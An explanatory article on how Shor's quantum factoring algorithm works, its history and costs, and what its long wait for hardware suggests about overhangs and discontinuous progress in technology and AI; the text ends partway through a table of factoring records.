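# Shor's algorithm: a code-breaking method that has waited for its hardware, and what it suggests about sudden jumps in AI

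## Background: the codes, the algorithm and the missing machine

Shor's algorithm is a method for finding the prime factors of large whole numbers on a quantum computer, a machine that stores and processes data in the quantum states of atoms, circuits or other small devices. The mathematician Peter Shor, then at AT&T's research laboratory, presented it in November 1994. With small changes, it also computes discrete logarithms. Mathematicians believe both problems are very hard for ordinary computers, and most of the cryptography that lets strangers communicate privately over the internet depends on one of them being hard. Anyone with a large enough quantum computer could therefore break that cryptography.

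In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, Shor described the quantum computer his algorithm needs as hypothetical and wrote that nobody yet knew how to build it. Thirty-two years later, engineers have built small quantum computers, but as of December 2026 none can run the algorithm on numbers large enough to protect anything. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, doubts that a machine capable of this will ever exist. Recht also points out that RSA, the best known of the threatened systems, is still in daily use and that no quantum computer has factored a number larger than 15 without help from someone who knew the answer. The cryptographer Samuel Jaques is less dismissive about the future, but writes in *Landscape of Quantum Computing* that today's chips manage a few dozen operations before noise swamps the result, while breaking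 RSA-2048 (RSA with a 2,048-bit key) would take more than a billion operations in a row.

In the first days of December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and is meant to resist quantum attack. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves are affected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) lists these findings separately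 from an Anthropic result of the same week, a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that outside cryptographers judged impractical. If the undisclosed weaknesses do affect RSA, it could be broken without a quantum computer, while Shor's algorithm would still lack the hardware it needs.

### Public-key cryptography and its two hard problems

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key beforehand, and somebody had to carry it. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, mention private couriers and registered mail as ways to deliver it. These methods do not suit a network, because n users form (n² − n)/2 possible pairs. A thousand users make 499,500 pairs, most of whom have never met.

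Diffie and Hellman proposed two solutions. In a public-key cryptosystem, each user has an enciphering key that anyone may look up and a deciphering key that stays private. Computing the private key from the public one must be infeasible in practice. In a public key distribution system, two people exchange messages in the open and arrive at the same secret number, which an eavesdropper who records the whole exchange cannot feasibly work out. Both schemes need a mathematical operation that is easy to carry out but infeasible to reverse.

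Diffie and Hellman had some suggestions for a public-key cryptosystem but considered the problem largely open. In 1978 Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published a practical system, named RSA after their initials, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. The user picks two large random primes, p and q, and publishes their product n = p × q. The user also picks a private number d that shares no factor with (p − 1)(q − 1), then computes a public number e such that e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To send a message, written as a number M, the sender computes M^e mod n, the remainder when M^e is divided by n. The receiver raises the result to the power d and takes the remainder mod n again to recover M.

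A small example shows which numbers must stay secret. Let p = 3 and q = 11, so that n = 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. Choosing d = 7 gives e = 3, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 20. The sender encrypts the message 4 by computing 4³ mod 33, which is 31. The receiver computes 31⁷ mod 33 and recovers 4. An eavesdropper knows 33, 3 and 31 but needs 20 to find d, and the obvious way to get it is to factor 33 into 3 and 11.

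Anyone can find the two primes that multiply to give 33. In RSA-2048 the product n has up to 617 decimal digits, and Farkas (2026), in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*, likens it to a padlock that everybody can see and prod. An ordinary computer can multiply the two primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets it recover them from n in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that no such method exists. Confidence in RSA comes from decades of failed attempts to find one, so a new idea could always have broken it.

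The two RSA keys also work in the opposite order. If the owner applies the private key to a message, anyone can use the public key to check that the message came from the owner. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* (2025) lists documents, software and the identity of websites as things people verify with digital signatures. An attacker who could factor n could therefore forge messages as well as read them.

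The key exchange that Diffie and Hellman proposed relies on a different operation. Given a prime p and a base a, each party chooses a secret exponent X and computes Y = a^X mod p. Repeated squaring makes this fast even when X is enormous. *New Directions in Cryptography*, a set of course notes from the National Technical University of Athens, uses X = 18 as an example: four squarings turn a into a¹⁶, and multiplying by a², which has already been computed, gives a¹⁸. A 2,048-bit exponent needs at most about four thousand multiplications. For a well-chosen p, the notes estimate that finding X from Y, known as taking the discrete logarithm of Y, requires about the square root of p operations, which is infeasible when p has hundreds of digits. Mathematicians have found better methods since 1976, but none is practical for the primes now in use.

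For example, let p = 11 and a = 2. One person secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ mod 11 = 8. The other secretly picks 6 and sends 2⁶ mod 11 = 9. The first computes 9³ mod 11 and the second computes 8⁶ mod 11, and both get 3, a number that neither of them sent. To find this shared number, an eavesdropper who saw 8 and 9 would have to recover one of the secret exponents.

Elliptic curve cryptography has the same structure, but it replaces numbers modulo p with points on a curve and a rule that combines any two points into a third. A user combines a public starting point with itself a secret number of times and publishes the resulting point. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* (2026) describes the attacker's task as finding the secret number that connects two points, which is a discrete logarithm for curve points. The curve version is harder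 for ordinary computers to solve at a given key length, so 256-bit keys are common where RSA needs thousands of bits.

Most connections use public-key methods only at the start, to agree on a key for a faster conventional cipher that encrypts the rest of the traffic. Shor's algorithm does not break those conventional ciphers, but an attacker who uses it to recover the agreed key from the opening exchange can read everything that follows.

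### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can also be in a superposition of the two, which physicists describe with two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit ends the superposition and gives either 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude's size. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex. A group of n qubits has one amplitude for every possible string of n bits, 2ⁿ in all, so a full description of 50 qubits takes more than a quadrillion numbers.

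A quantum computer can put its qubits into a superposition of every candidate divisor of a large number and run a single calculation that acts on all of them. This is the origin of the popular belief that a quantum computer tries every answer at once and then reads out the right one. But measurement returns only one candidate, at random, and destroys the rest. For a number hundreds of digits long, that candidate is almost certainly useless, and a random guess would have done as well.

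What makes the machine more than an expensive set of dice is interference. Shor works through a small example, which is simpler still without a control qubit that stays fixed throughout. Take an operation on one qubit (a gate) that acts as follows:

|0⟩ → (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2
|1⟩ → (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

Given a definite 0 or a definite 1, the gate produces a state that yields 0 half the time and 1 half the time when measured. If the input is instead the superposition (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, the output's amplitude for 0 receives ½ from the first part of the input and −½ from the second, and these cancel. The amplitude for 1 receives ½ from each part, which adds up to 1, so a measurement will certainly give 1. With a plus sign in the input instead of the minus sign, the output would certainly be 0. The sign therefore determines the result, even though measuring either input directly would give 0 or 1 with equal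 probability.

Designing a quantum algorithm means arranging gates so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of useful answers reinforce each other. The problem must have some regularity that the gates can exploit, and for most problems nobody knows an arrangement that gives an enormous speed-up. Factoring contains a hidden repeating pattern, and Shor found an arrangement that cancels everything except the length of the repeat.

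Real devices make errors far too often for long calculations, so engineers use error-correcting codes to spread each reliable quantum bit, called a logical qubit, over many physical qubits. A physical qubit is a single device, such as an atom or a circuit. In a November 2026 experiment, Quantinuum and JPMorganChase used 97 physical qubits to run an algorithm on 12 logical ones (Quantum.world, *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026*). *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 23,000 physical qubits, assuming an unusually error-resistant type of device.

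### Two inputs and two kinds of overhang

Breaking RSA with Shor's algorithm requires both the algorithm and a quantum computer powerful enough to run it on real keys, so the capability arrives only when the later of the two does. The algorithm dates from 1994, and the machine will arrive at some unknown date after 2026, if at all. If Shor had found the algorithm in 1984, no key would be broken any sooner, unless the extra decade had drawn more engineers to work on the hardware.

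The years between the two dates are an overhang, and its type depends on which input came first. In an insight overhang, an idea is known but can't have its full effect because the hardware it needs does not exist yet. Shor's algorithm is a clear case, now more than three decades old. In a hardware overhang, hardware is plentiful but a missing idea, permission or decision limits its effect. If chemists had been simulating molecules on large, reliable quantum computers since the 1980s, and nobody had thought of using the machines on prime numbers, there would have been a hardware overhang. Once Shor's paper appeared, breaking RSA would have taken roughly as long as writing the program.

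That imagined history differs from the real one in speed as well as in order. In a simple model, capability at any time is the lesser of what known ideas would allow and what existing machines would allow. When machines are the limit, capability rises only as fast as people can build them, which usually takes years of spending, factory construction and failed prototypes. When ideas are the limit and the machines already exist, one publication can raise capability all the way to the hardware's limit. In this model, a sudden jump is more likely to come from a hardware overhang than from an insight overhang, though an insight overhang could still end abruptly if the machine is useless for the purpose until it reaches some threshold size.

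This picture is too simple in one respect. The two inputs are not independent, because new ideas can reduce the size of the machine that a task requires. Google records that the estimate for factoring RSA-2048 fell from a billion physical qubits in 2012 to a million in 2025. M is therefore the date when the improving machines that engineers can build meet the falling requirements of the best known method.

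Stored-up inputs matter to people who study AI because some people fear that a pause in AI progress could turn out worse for safety than steady growth. Progress in AI also comes from both better algorithms and more or better computer chips, and this worry is usually about chips. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a thought experiment in which governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so on the first day after it developers can train systems with far more computing power than anyone had used before. Capabilities might then grow extremely fast until they rejoin the old trend, or there might be a discontinuity, in which many years of progress at the earlier rate arrive at once. Safety researchers would have had less time to work with the most advanced models,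 and everyone else would have had less time to get used to each level of capability before the next one appeared.

Unused capability could also build up without a ban. The world could have plenty of data centres but lack an algorithm that nobody has thought of yet, or it could have a published method that works only at a scale no data centre has reached. The second case is closer to Shor's algorithm. AI Impacts treats a technical stall, followed by a new approach and rapid growth, as a separate concern from a ban. The group is sceptical that a ban would lead to the catch-up growth that the overhang argument predicts. It looked through several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies and found no good example of such growth after an outside interruption.

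## How Shor's algorithm works

Shor's algorithm factors a number indirectly, by finding how long a certain sequence of remainders runs before it repeats. Simple arithmetic then turns that length into the factors. Only finding the length requires a quantum computer. In writing on quantum factoring, N usually stands for the number to factor and n for the number of bits in N. For RSA-2048, N is the public product of two primes and n is 2,048.

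### From a repeating sequence to the factors

The algorithm first picks a random whole number g between 1 and N. An ordinary computer then calculates gcd(g, N), the greatest common divisor of the two, using Euclid's method, which is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. If the result is not 1, it is a factor of N, but for an RSA key the chance of this is negligible. If it is 1, the next step concerns the sequence of remainders left when g, g², g³ and so on are each divided by N. There are only finitely many possible remainders, so the sequence must repeat, and because g shares no factor with N, every cycle includes 1. The smallest positive exponent r for which g^r leaves remainder 1 is called the order of g.

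Suppose r is even. Then g^r − 1 is a multiple of N, and it splits like any difference of two squares:

g^r − 1 = (g^(r/2) − 1)(g^(r/2) + 1)

N cannot divide the left bracket, because g^(r/2) would then leave remainder 1 and the order would be r/2 or less. If N does not divide the right bracket either, each bracket is divisible by exactly one of N's two primes. Computing gcd(g^(r/2) − 1, N) and gcd(g^(r/2) + 1, N) gives both primes. Shor credits this part of the method to a 1976 paper by Miller.

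In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo and colleagues work through the case N = 77 with g = 18. The remainders begin 18, 16, 57 and first reach 1 at the thirtieth power, so r = 30. Half of 30 is 15, and 18¹⁵ leaves remainder 43. Subtracting and adding 1 gives 42 and 44, and the factors of 77 are gcd(42, 77) = 7 and gcd(44, 77) = 11. Drawing g = 15 would have failed. Its remainders are 15, 71, 64, 36 and 1, so r = 5, but the method needs an even r and would have to draw another g.

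An even order can also fail. The order of 24 is 30, but 24¹⁵ leaves remainder 76, which is equivalent to −1 modulo 77. The right bracket is therefore a multiple of 77, and the two greatest common divisors are 1 and 77.

Both failures have the same cause. Drawing g at random amounts to drawing its remainders modulo p and modulo q independently. Each remainder has its own order, and r is the least common multiple of the two. The draw fails exactly when 2 divides both orders the same number of times. If that number is zero, r is odd. If it is positive, g^(r/2) is −1 modulo each prime and therefore modulo N. For g = 18 the orders are 3 and 10, so the draw succeeds. It fails for g = 15, where the orders are 1 and 5, and for g = 24, where they are 6 and 10.

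Exactly half of the non-zero remainders modulo a prime have the highest possible count, and the rest have lower counts. No single count therefore has a probability above one half, so whatever the count for p, the count for q matches it at most half the time. Each draw succeeds with probability at least one half, and the chance that ten draws all fail is at most 1 in 1,024. For 77, the chance of success is exactly one half, since 30 of the 60 values of g that share no factor with 77 work.

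### Finding the order by interference

Anyone can find the order of 18 modulo 77 by writing out thirty remainders. For RSA-2048, the order r of a random g typically has about as many digits as N, so no ordinary computer could write out a list that long. A quantum computer has to find r without producing the list.

The algorithm uses two groups of qubits, an exponent register and a result register. The exponent register starts in a superposition of every whole number e from 0 to Q − 1, where Q is a power of two and at least N². The machine then computes g^e mod N into the result register, pairing each exponent with its remainder. Measuring both registers at this point would give one random exponent and its remainder, which a laptop could also compute.

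Suppose instead that the operator measures only the result register and reads 57. This measurement is optional and does not affect the final probabilities, but it makes the next step easier to follow. With N = 77 and g = 18, the exponents that give 57 are 3, 33, 63, 93 and so on, and the exponent register is now in a superposition of these. The operator wants the spacing between them, which is 30. But measuring the exponent register now would return just one of them, and a new run would probably produce a list with a different starting point, so comparing runs would not help.

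The quantum Fourier transform makes the probability of each outcome depend on the spacing of the exponents in the superposition, not on where they start. For each possible outcome c, it adds up one contribution from every exponent. The contribution from exponent e is like an arrow of fixed length, turned through ec/Q of a full circle. From 3 to 33, and again from 33 to 63, the arrow turns by a further 30c/Q of a circle. If 30c/Q is very close to a whole number, the arrows point in nearly the same direction and add up to a large amplitude. For most other values of c, they point all round the circle and cancel. Starting at 4 instead of 3 only rotates all the arrows together, which doesn't change the probabilities. A measurement is therefore very likely to return a c close to a multiple of Q/r.

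For N = 77, the smallest power of two above N² is Q = 8,192, and the multiples of 8,192/30 lie about 273 apart. Suppose the measurement returns c = 1,911. Then c/Q is about 0.23328, which is close to a fraction whose denominator is r. A method called continued fractions finds the candidates. It inverts the number, sets aside the whole part and repeats with what is left. This yields increasingly accurate fractions: 1/4, 3/13, 7/30, 136/583 and so on. The last one with a denominator below 77 is 7/30, so r = 30. An ordinary computer can check this by confirming that 18³⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 77.

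Some runs return less information. If c had been 1,638, the method would have given 1/5, which is 6/30 in lowest terms, and the operator would have tried r = 5. The check would have failed, because 18⁵ leaves remainder 65 instead of 1. Shor suggests testing small multiples of the failed candidate, which here leads to 30, or taking the least common multiple of the candidates from two runs. Either approach keeps the expected number of runs roughly constant as N grows.

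Q must be at least N² because of the continued fractions step. Two different fractions with denominators below N can be almost as close together as 1/N², so the measured value must be accurate enough to tell them apart. A register half as long would usually still separate the peaks, but several fractions would fit the same measurement. N has n bits, so N² has about 2n, and the original algorithm uses an exponent of about 2n qubits, or 4,096 for RSA-2048. Later variants, such as the one by Ekerå and Håstad, use a shorter exponent.

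### Where the work goes

Nearly all the computation goes into finding g^e mod N for a superposition of exponents. An ordinary computer calculates the constants g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on in advance. Each qubit of the exponent determines whether the quantum circuit multiplies the result register by the matching constant. This takes 2n multiplications. The number of multiplications matters more than the memory the exponent occupies, because the machine can measure each exponent qubit after its multiplication and reuse it for the next.

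Multiplication takes more steps on a quantum computer than on an ordinary one because every step must be reversible. An ordinary chip discards its intermediate results, but in a quantum computer leftover data would distinguish branches of the calculation that should cancel, and the interference would fail. The circuit therefore writes each product into a fresh register, then runs a second multiplication in reverse to return the old register to zero.

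In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå first count the Toffoli gates in a plain version of the algorithm, then improve on it. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and is a building block of reversible arithmetic. Factoring an n-bit number takes 2n multiplications, each multiplication takes 2n additions modulo N, each of these takes five ordinary additions, and each ordinary addition takes 2n Toffoli gates. The total is 40n³, or about 340 billion gates for RSA-2048. By comparison, Shor's construction of the Fourier transform on 4,096 qubits needs about 8.4 million gates, and leaving out most of them loses little accuracy.

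An ordinary computer can raise one number of this size to one power in under a second. The quantum version takes much longer, which Gidney and Ekerå attribute to the overhead of error correction.

### Discrete logarithms and hidden subgroups

To find a discrete logarithm, the attacker must recover the secret exponent d from x = g^d mod p. Shor's circuit holds superpositions of numbers a and b in two exponent registers and computes g^a × x^(−b) mod p. Because x is g^d, this equals g^(a − bd) mod p. The value stays the same if a increases by d while b increases by 1. On a grid of all pairs (a, b), the function repeats along a line whose slope determines d.

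A Fourier transform on both exponent registers finds the slant. In the idealised version, the measurement returns a pair of numbers (j, k) for which dj + k is a multiple of p − 1. The small key exchange in the previous section had p = 11 and base 2, and one person sent the number 8. An eavesdropper who ran the algorithm on 8 might measure j = 7 and k = 9. The only d from 0 to 9 for which 7d + 9 is a multiple of 10 is 3, which was that person's secret. Real circuits use registers whose size is a power of two rather than p − 1, so the relation holds only approximately and the attacker has to round, much as in factoring.

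Shor observed that the method relies on very few properties of numbers modulo p. It therefore also works for elliptic curves, where only the amount of computation needed to evaluate the function changes.

Mathematicians describe factoring and discrete logarithms as cases of the hidden subgroup problem. A group is a collection of things that one can combine and uncombine, such as the whole numbers under addition, and a subgroup is a smaller group inside it, such as the multiples of 30. The problem is to find an unknown subgroup by evaluating a function that takes the same value at two points exactly when their difference belongs to that subgroup. With g = 18 and N = 77, the group is the whole numbers, the function is 18^e mod 77 and the hidden subgroup is the multiples of 30. For a discrete logarithm, the group consists of pairs of numbers and the hidden subgroup consists of the multiples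 of (d, 1). In both groups, the order of combining doesn't matter, and the Fourier transform turns the function's repetition into a measurement that reveals the subgroup.

### The cost on an ordinary computer

The simplest classical method is trial division, which tests every possible divisor up to the square root of N. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) puts this at up to 2^(n/2) divisions for an n-bit number, or 2¹⁰²⁴ for RSA-2048. The best known general method, the number field sieve, dates from 1990 and is far faster. It collects many relations between integers that break down into small primes, then combines them to produce two squares whose difference is a multiple of N. Much as in Shor's algorithm, the last step is to compute a greatest common divisor, which gives a factor at least half the time.

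Thomé (2024), in *Large-scale computational records for public-key cryptography*, gives the sieve's running time as

exp((64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

raised to the power 1 + o(1), where o(1) is a correction that shrinks towards zero as N grows. With the correction set to zero, the formula gives about e⁸¹ steps for RSA-2048, or 2¹¹⁷. The table compares this with the other methods. The entries for Shor's algorithm leave out the constant factor of 40 in the plain version, which would add about 5 to each exponent.

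| Method | Approximate steps for n bits | 2,048-bit key | 4,096-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 2^(n/2) | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2²⁰⁴⁸ |
| Number field sieve | formula above | 2¹¹⁷ | 2¹⁵⁶ |
| Shor's algorithm | n³ | 2³³ | 2³⁶ |

The steps are not of equal size, since one reliable quantum operation takes far longer than one operation on an ordinary chip, so the growth from column to column is more informative. Doubling the length of the key multiplies the sieve's work by several hundred billion and Shor's by eight. RSA's users can always stay ahead of ordinary computers by choosing a longer key, but this barely helps against a quantum computer, because the attacker's main task is modular exponentiation, the same operation that users perform to encrypt. Shor speculated that a more efficient quantum method of multiplication might one day make breaking RSA on a quantum computer faster, for very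 large keys, than encrypting with it on an ordinary one.

The figure of 2¹¹⁷ is uncertain. Thomé argues that setting the correction to zero is unsound at practical sizes and does not trust extrapolations beyond about 1,024 bits. Factoring RSA-250, an 829-bit number, took about 2,900 core-years in 2020 (one core-year is one processor core running for a year). Scaling that up by the formula gives over 600 trillion core-years for RSA-2048, but this is the kind of extrapolation Thomé distrusts. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* reports a similar level of difficulty from a model used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which rates RSA-2048 at about 112 bits of security, or roughly 2¹¹² steps. Even if these estimates were too high by a few powers of two, today's computers still could not break the key.

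The larger uncertainty is whether a much better classical method exists, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers. Ronald de Wolf's lecture notes, *Quantum Computing* (2019), describe the absence of a fast classical algorithm as a conjecture on which much of modern cryptography depends. Mathematicians believe they know the sieve's running time, but they haven't proved that either. Thomé, who has helped to set factoring records, doubts that a formula as odd as the sieve's reflects the true difficulty of the problem. Thomé does not rule out a breakthrough, and thinks one might go unnoticed if its discoverer kept quiet. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses they announced in December 2026 had always existed.

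Computer scientists had generally accepted that an ordinary computer can imitate any physical computing device with only a moderate slowdown, meaning that the time grows as some fixed power of the original. Shor's result shows that this belief is false if factoring is hard for ordinary computers, which nobody has proved, and if large quantum computers are possible. Shor also pointed out that a general method for simulating quantum systems efficiently on an ordinary computer would provide a fast way to factor, even if nobody ever built a useful quantum computer.

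### From Feynman to Shor

The idea of a quantum computer came more than a decade before the algorithm. Around 1980 the physicist Paul Benioff showed that a machine obeying quantum mechanics could do everything an ordinary computer can. Richard Feynman argued in 1982 that ordinary computers would need enormous time to simulate quantum systems, and suggested that a quantum computer might avoid this. Yuri Manin had reached much the same conclusion in the Soviet Union in 1980, as Shor notes in *Introduction to Quantum Algorithms*. In 1985 David Deutsch defined an abstract quantum computer and asked whether it could outperform conventional computers on ordinary problems.

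For several years there was little evidence that a quantum computer could outperform an ordinary one. In 1992 Deutsch and Richard Jozsa found a problem that a quantum computer solves quickly with certainty, but an ordinary computer can also solve it quickly if it may guess at random and occasionally be wrong. In 1993 Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani found a problem on which the quantum computer kept its advantage even when random guessing was allowed, though Shor considered the problem contrived. Shor had heard Vazirani speak about the work at Bell Labs in 1992 and began looking for a real problem on which a quantum computer would do better. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022), Shor recalls making little progress until he saw a paper by Daniel Simon.

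*On the Power of Quantum Computation* (Simon, 1997), the journal version of that paper, considers a function on n-bit strings that hides a mask, the string s. Two different inputs give the same output exactly when flipping the bits where s has a 1 turns one into the other. Simon's routine applies a simple Fourier transform, evaluates the function and applies the transform again. Interference then cancels every outcome except strings that share an even number of 1s with s. About n such strings give enough equations to work out s. Simon proved that an ordinary computer needs exponential time if it can only feed in inputs and look at outputs. No such proof carries over to factoring, because someone factoring N can examine N itself and is not restricted to evaluating a function.

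Shor was on the programme committee for STOC 1994, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and saw the paper there. The committee rejected it, although Shor argued in its favour. Simon's function has a kind of period, and Shor knew that discrete logarithms also involve one. Shor's first attempt at computing them solved only a special case that ordinary computers could already handle, but it encouraged Shor to continue. Shor solved the general case after realising that the Fourier transform could use a number somewhat larger than p − 1 instead of matching it exactly.

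By April 1994 Shor had an algorithm for discrete logarithms. Jeff Lagarias, a colleague at Bell Labs, checked it and found one small error that was easy to fix. Shor presented the result at a Tuesday seminar and worked out how to factor later that week. *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021), by the physicist John Preskill, also puts the interval at days. The weekend after the seminar, Vazirani telephoned to say he had heard that Shor could factor on a quantum computer. The seminar had been about discrete logarithms, and the news had changed as it spread, but Shor had solved factoring by the time of the call.

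STOC took place in May 1994 and its committee had chosen the papers some months before, so the path from Simon's problem to factoring probably took half a year or less. The other main ingredients were much older. Miller had linked factoring to orders in 1976, and Deutsch had described his model of a quantum computer in 1985. In principle, somebody could have found the algorithm several years earlier without better hardware. Shor suspects it mattered that Feynman and Deutsch were both thinking about the foundations of quantum mechanics, a subject many physicists avoided. He suggests that physicists who avoid thinking about the theory's strangeness may also avoid thinking about its possible uses.

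Word spread quickly. Shor spoke at a number theory conference at Cornell in early May, and Vazirani presented the algorithm in Santa Fe in mid-May. Alexei Kitaev heard of the result in Russia but could not get the paper, so he worked out a different proof. Daniel Bernstein, who later coined the term post-quantum cryptography, was a graduate student in the Cornell audience. In *As expensive as a plane flight* (2025), on the cr.yp.to blog, he recalls seeing no reason at the time to care about attacks that relied on hypothetical computers. Shor announced both algorithms in a single abstract in *Algorithms for Quantum Computation* (1994), an early version of the paper. The conference version appeared in November in the proceedings of a symposium in Santa Fe. It began on page 124, directly after Simon's paper, which the symposium had accepted after STOC rejected it.

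## Which measures of progress jumped in 1994 and which did not

In 1994 the number of steps a quantum computer would need to factor a large number fell enormously, but the difficulty of breaking an actual RSA key did not change. Whether 1994 brought a sudden advance therefore depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) expresses the size of a discontinuity as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, which works for any measure with a record of past progress.

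Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five of those years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed years are subtracted, a record that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend in a day has no discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation, which a researcher judged case by case.

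### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts wanted to know how often technologies jump, as a starting point for thinking about AI. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes collecting about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from acquaintances, questions on Facebook and Quora, image searches for steep graphs, and a public appeal. The appeal offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example, according to *Discover* magazine. Researchers dropped many suggestions for lack of data. They were searching for jumps and had no formal selection procedure, so their results give at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

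*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends in the main study, and ten events caused these discontinuities. Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust discontinuities, and only five of those were robust. The paper gives the number of trends as 37 at the start but 38 in the summary.

| Event | Year | Measure | Size in years |
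|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
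| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Grace leaves open whether jumps come from insights more often than from "turning known cranks of progress". None of these ten came from an idea alone, since each was recorded only after somebody had built or made something. The superconductor jump comes closest to being the result of an idea alone. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, and most had been working with alloys. In 1986 two researchers tried a ceramic containing oxygen instead. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was around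 125. Nuclear weapons also depended on recent physics, but the project that built them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The Paris Gun may have needed no new idea. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building.

The study offers little evidence about Shor's algorithm, because all of its trends track things that people built, made or did, and none tracks the best method known on paper. The two software trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, contained no discontinuity of ten years or more.

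### Four measures of progress in code-breaking

**Steps on an ideal quantum computer.** Before 1994, the best known way to factor on a quantum computer was to run an ordinary factoring method on it. Carl Pomerance devised one such method, the quadratic sieve, in 1981. The usual formula for its number of steps, exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)), gives about 2¹⁴⁶ for RSA-2048. The number field sieve cut that to about 2¹¹⁷ in 1990, so the work had halved about 29 times in nine years, or a little over three times a year. The plain version of Shor's algorithm takes about 2³⁸ operations, which is another 79 halvings. At the earlier rate, these would have taken 24 years. Only four years passed between 1990 and 1994, so the discontinuity is about 20 years.

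That is surprisingly small for such a famous result, but the calculation holds the key length fixed. An alternative is to fix the work at 2⁸⁰ steps and compare how long a number each algorithm can factor. The quadratic sieve can factor a number of about 715 bits, the number field sieve about 850 and Shor's algorithm about 31 million. If the length had been growing by a constant percentage each year, 1994 brought more than 500 years of progress at once. If it had been growing by a constant number of bits each year, 1994 brought about two million years of progress. These numbers are rough because the formulas are unreliable at particular sizes, a sieve step is not equivalent to a quantum operation, and the trend is based on only two earlier points. Progress jumped on every version of the calculation, but the size of the jump depends mostly on which measure and which trend one chooses.

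Shor's algorithm has contributed nothing to the record for **the largest number factored**. Most records concern challenge numbers that RSA Security began publishing in 1991, according to Scientific American. In April 1994, the same month Shor had the algorithm for discrete logarithms, a team using about 1,600 ordinary computers factored the 426-bit RSA-129 with the quadratic sieve. The record reached 512 bits in August 1999, a growth rate of 16 bits a year, which is close to the average since. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) lists 21 as the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware, while Recht's stricter count gives 15.

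**The cost of breaking a key in use** did not move in 1994 either, because no amount of money would have bought a quantum computer that could do it. The computing power needed on ordinary computers has fallen since, but it started extremely high. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that factoring an 896-bit number in September 2026 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year). *Is RSA broken?* estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder, which would take roughly a trillion GPU-years. Some uses of RSA may take less computing power to break. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, describes such an attack on RSA in its plain mathematical form, but calls it not very practical yet. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026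 might also make some keys easier to break.

No agreed unit exists for measuring how much cryptographers' beliefs and practices changed in 1994, so any size in years would be made up. Theorists heard about Shor's algorithm within weeks, but cryptographers went on choosing key lengths based on what ordinary computers could do. Nadia Heninger, one of the team behind the 2020 factoring record, told SciTechDaily that regular records are necessary for updating key-size recommendations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology plans to deprecate RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035, 41 years after Shor's paper.

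### How large a jump to RSA-2048 would be

The factoring record goes back far enough to serve as a worked example. *New RSA number factored* points out that the names of the challenge numbers are confusing, because some give the length in decimal digits and others in bits. RSA-260 has 260 digits, for instance, and RSA-896 has 896 bits.

| Number | Bits | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-155 | 512 | August 1999 |
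| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 |
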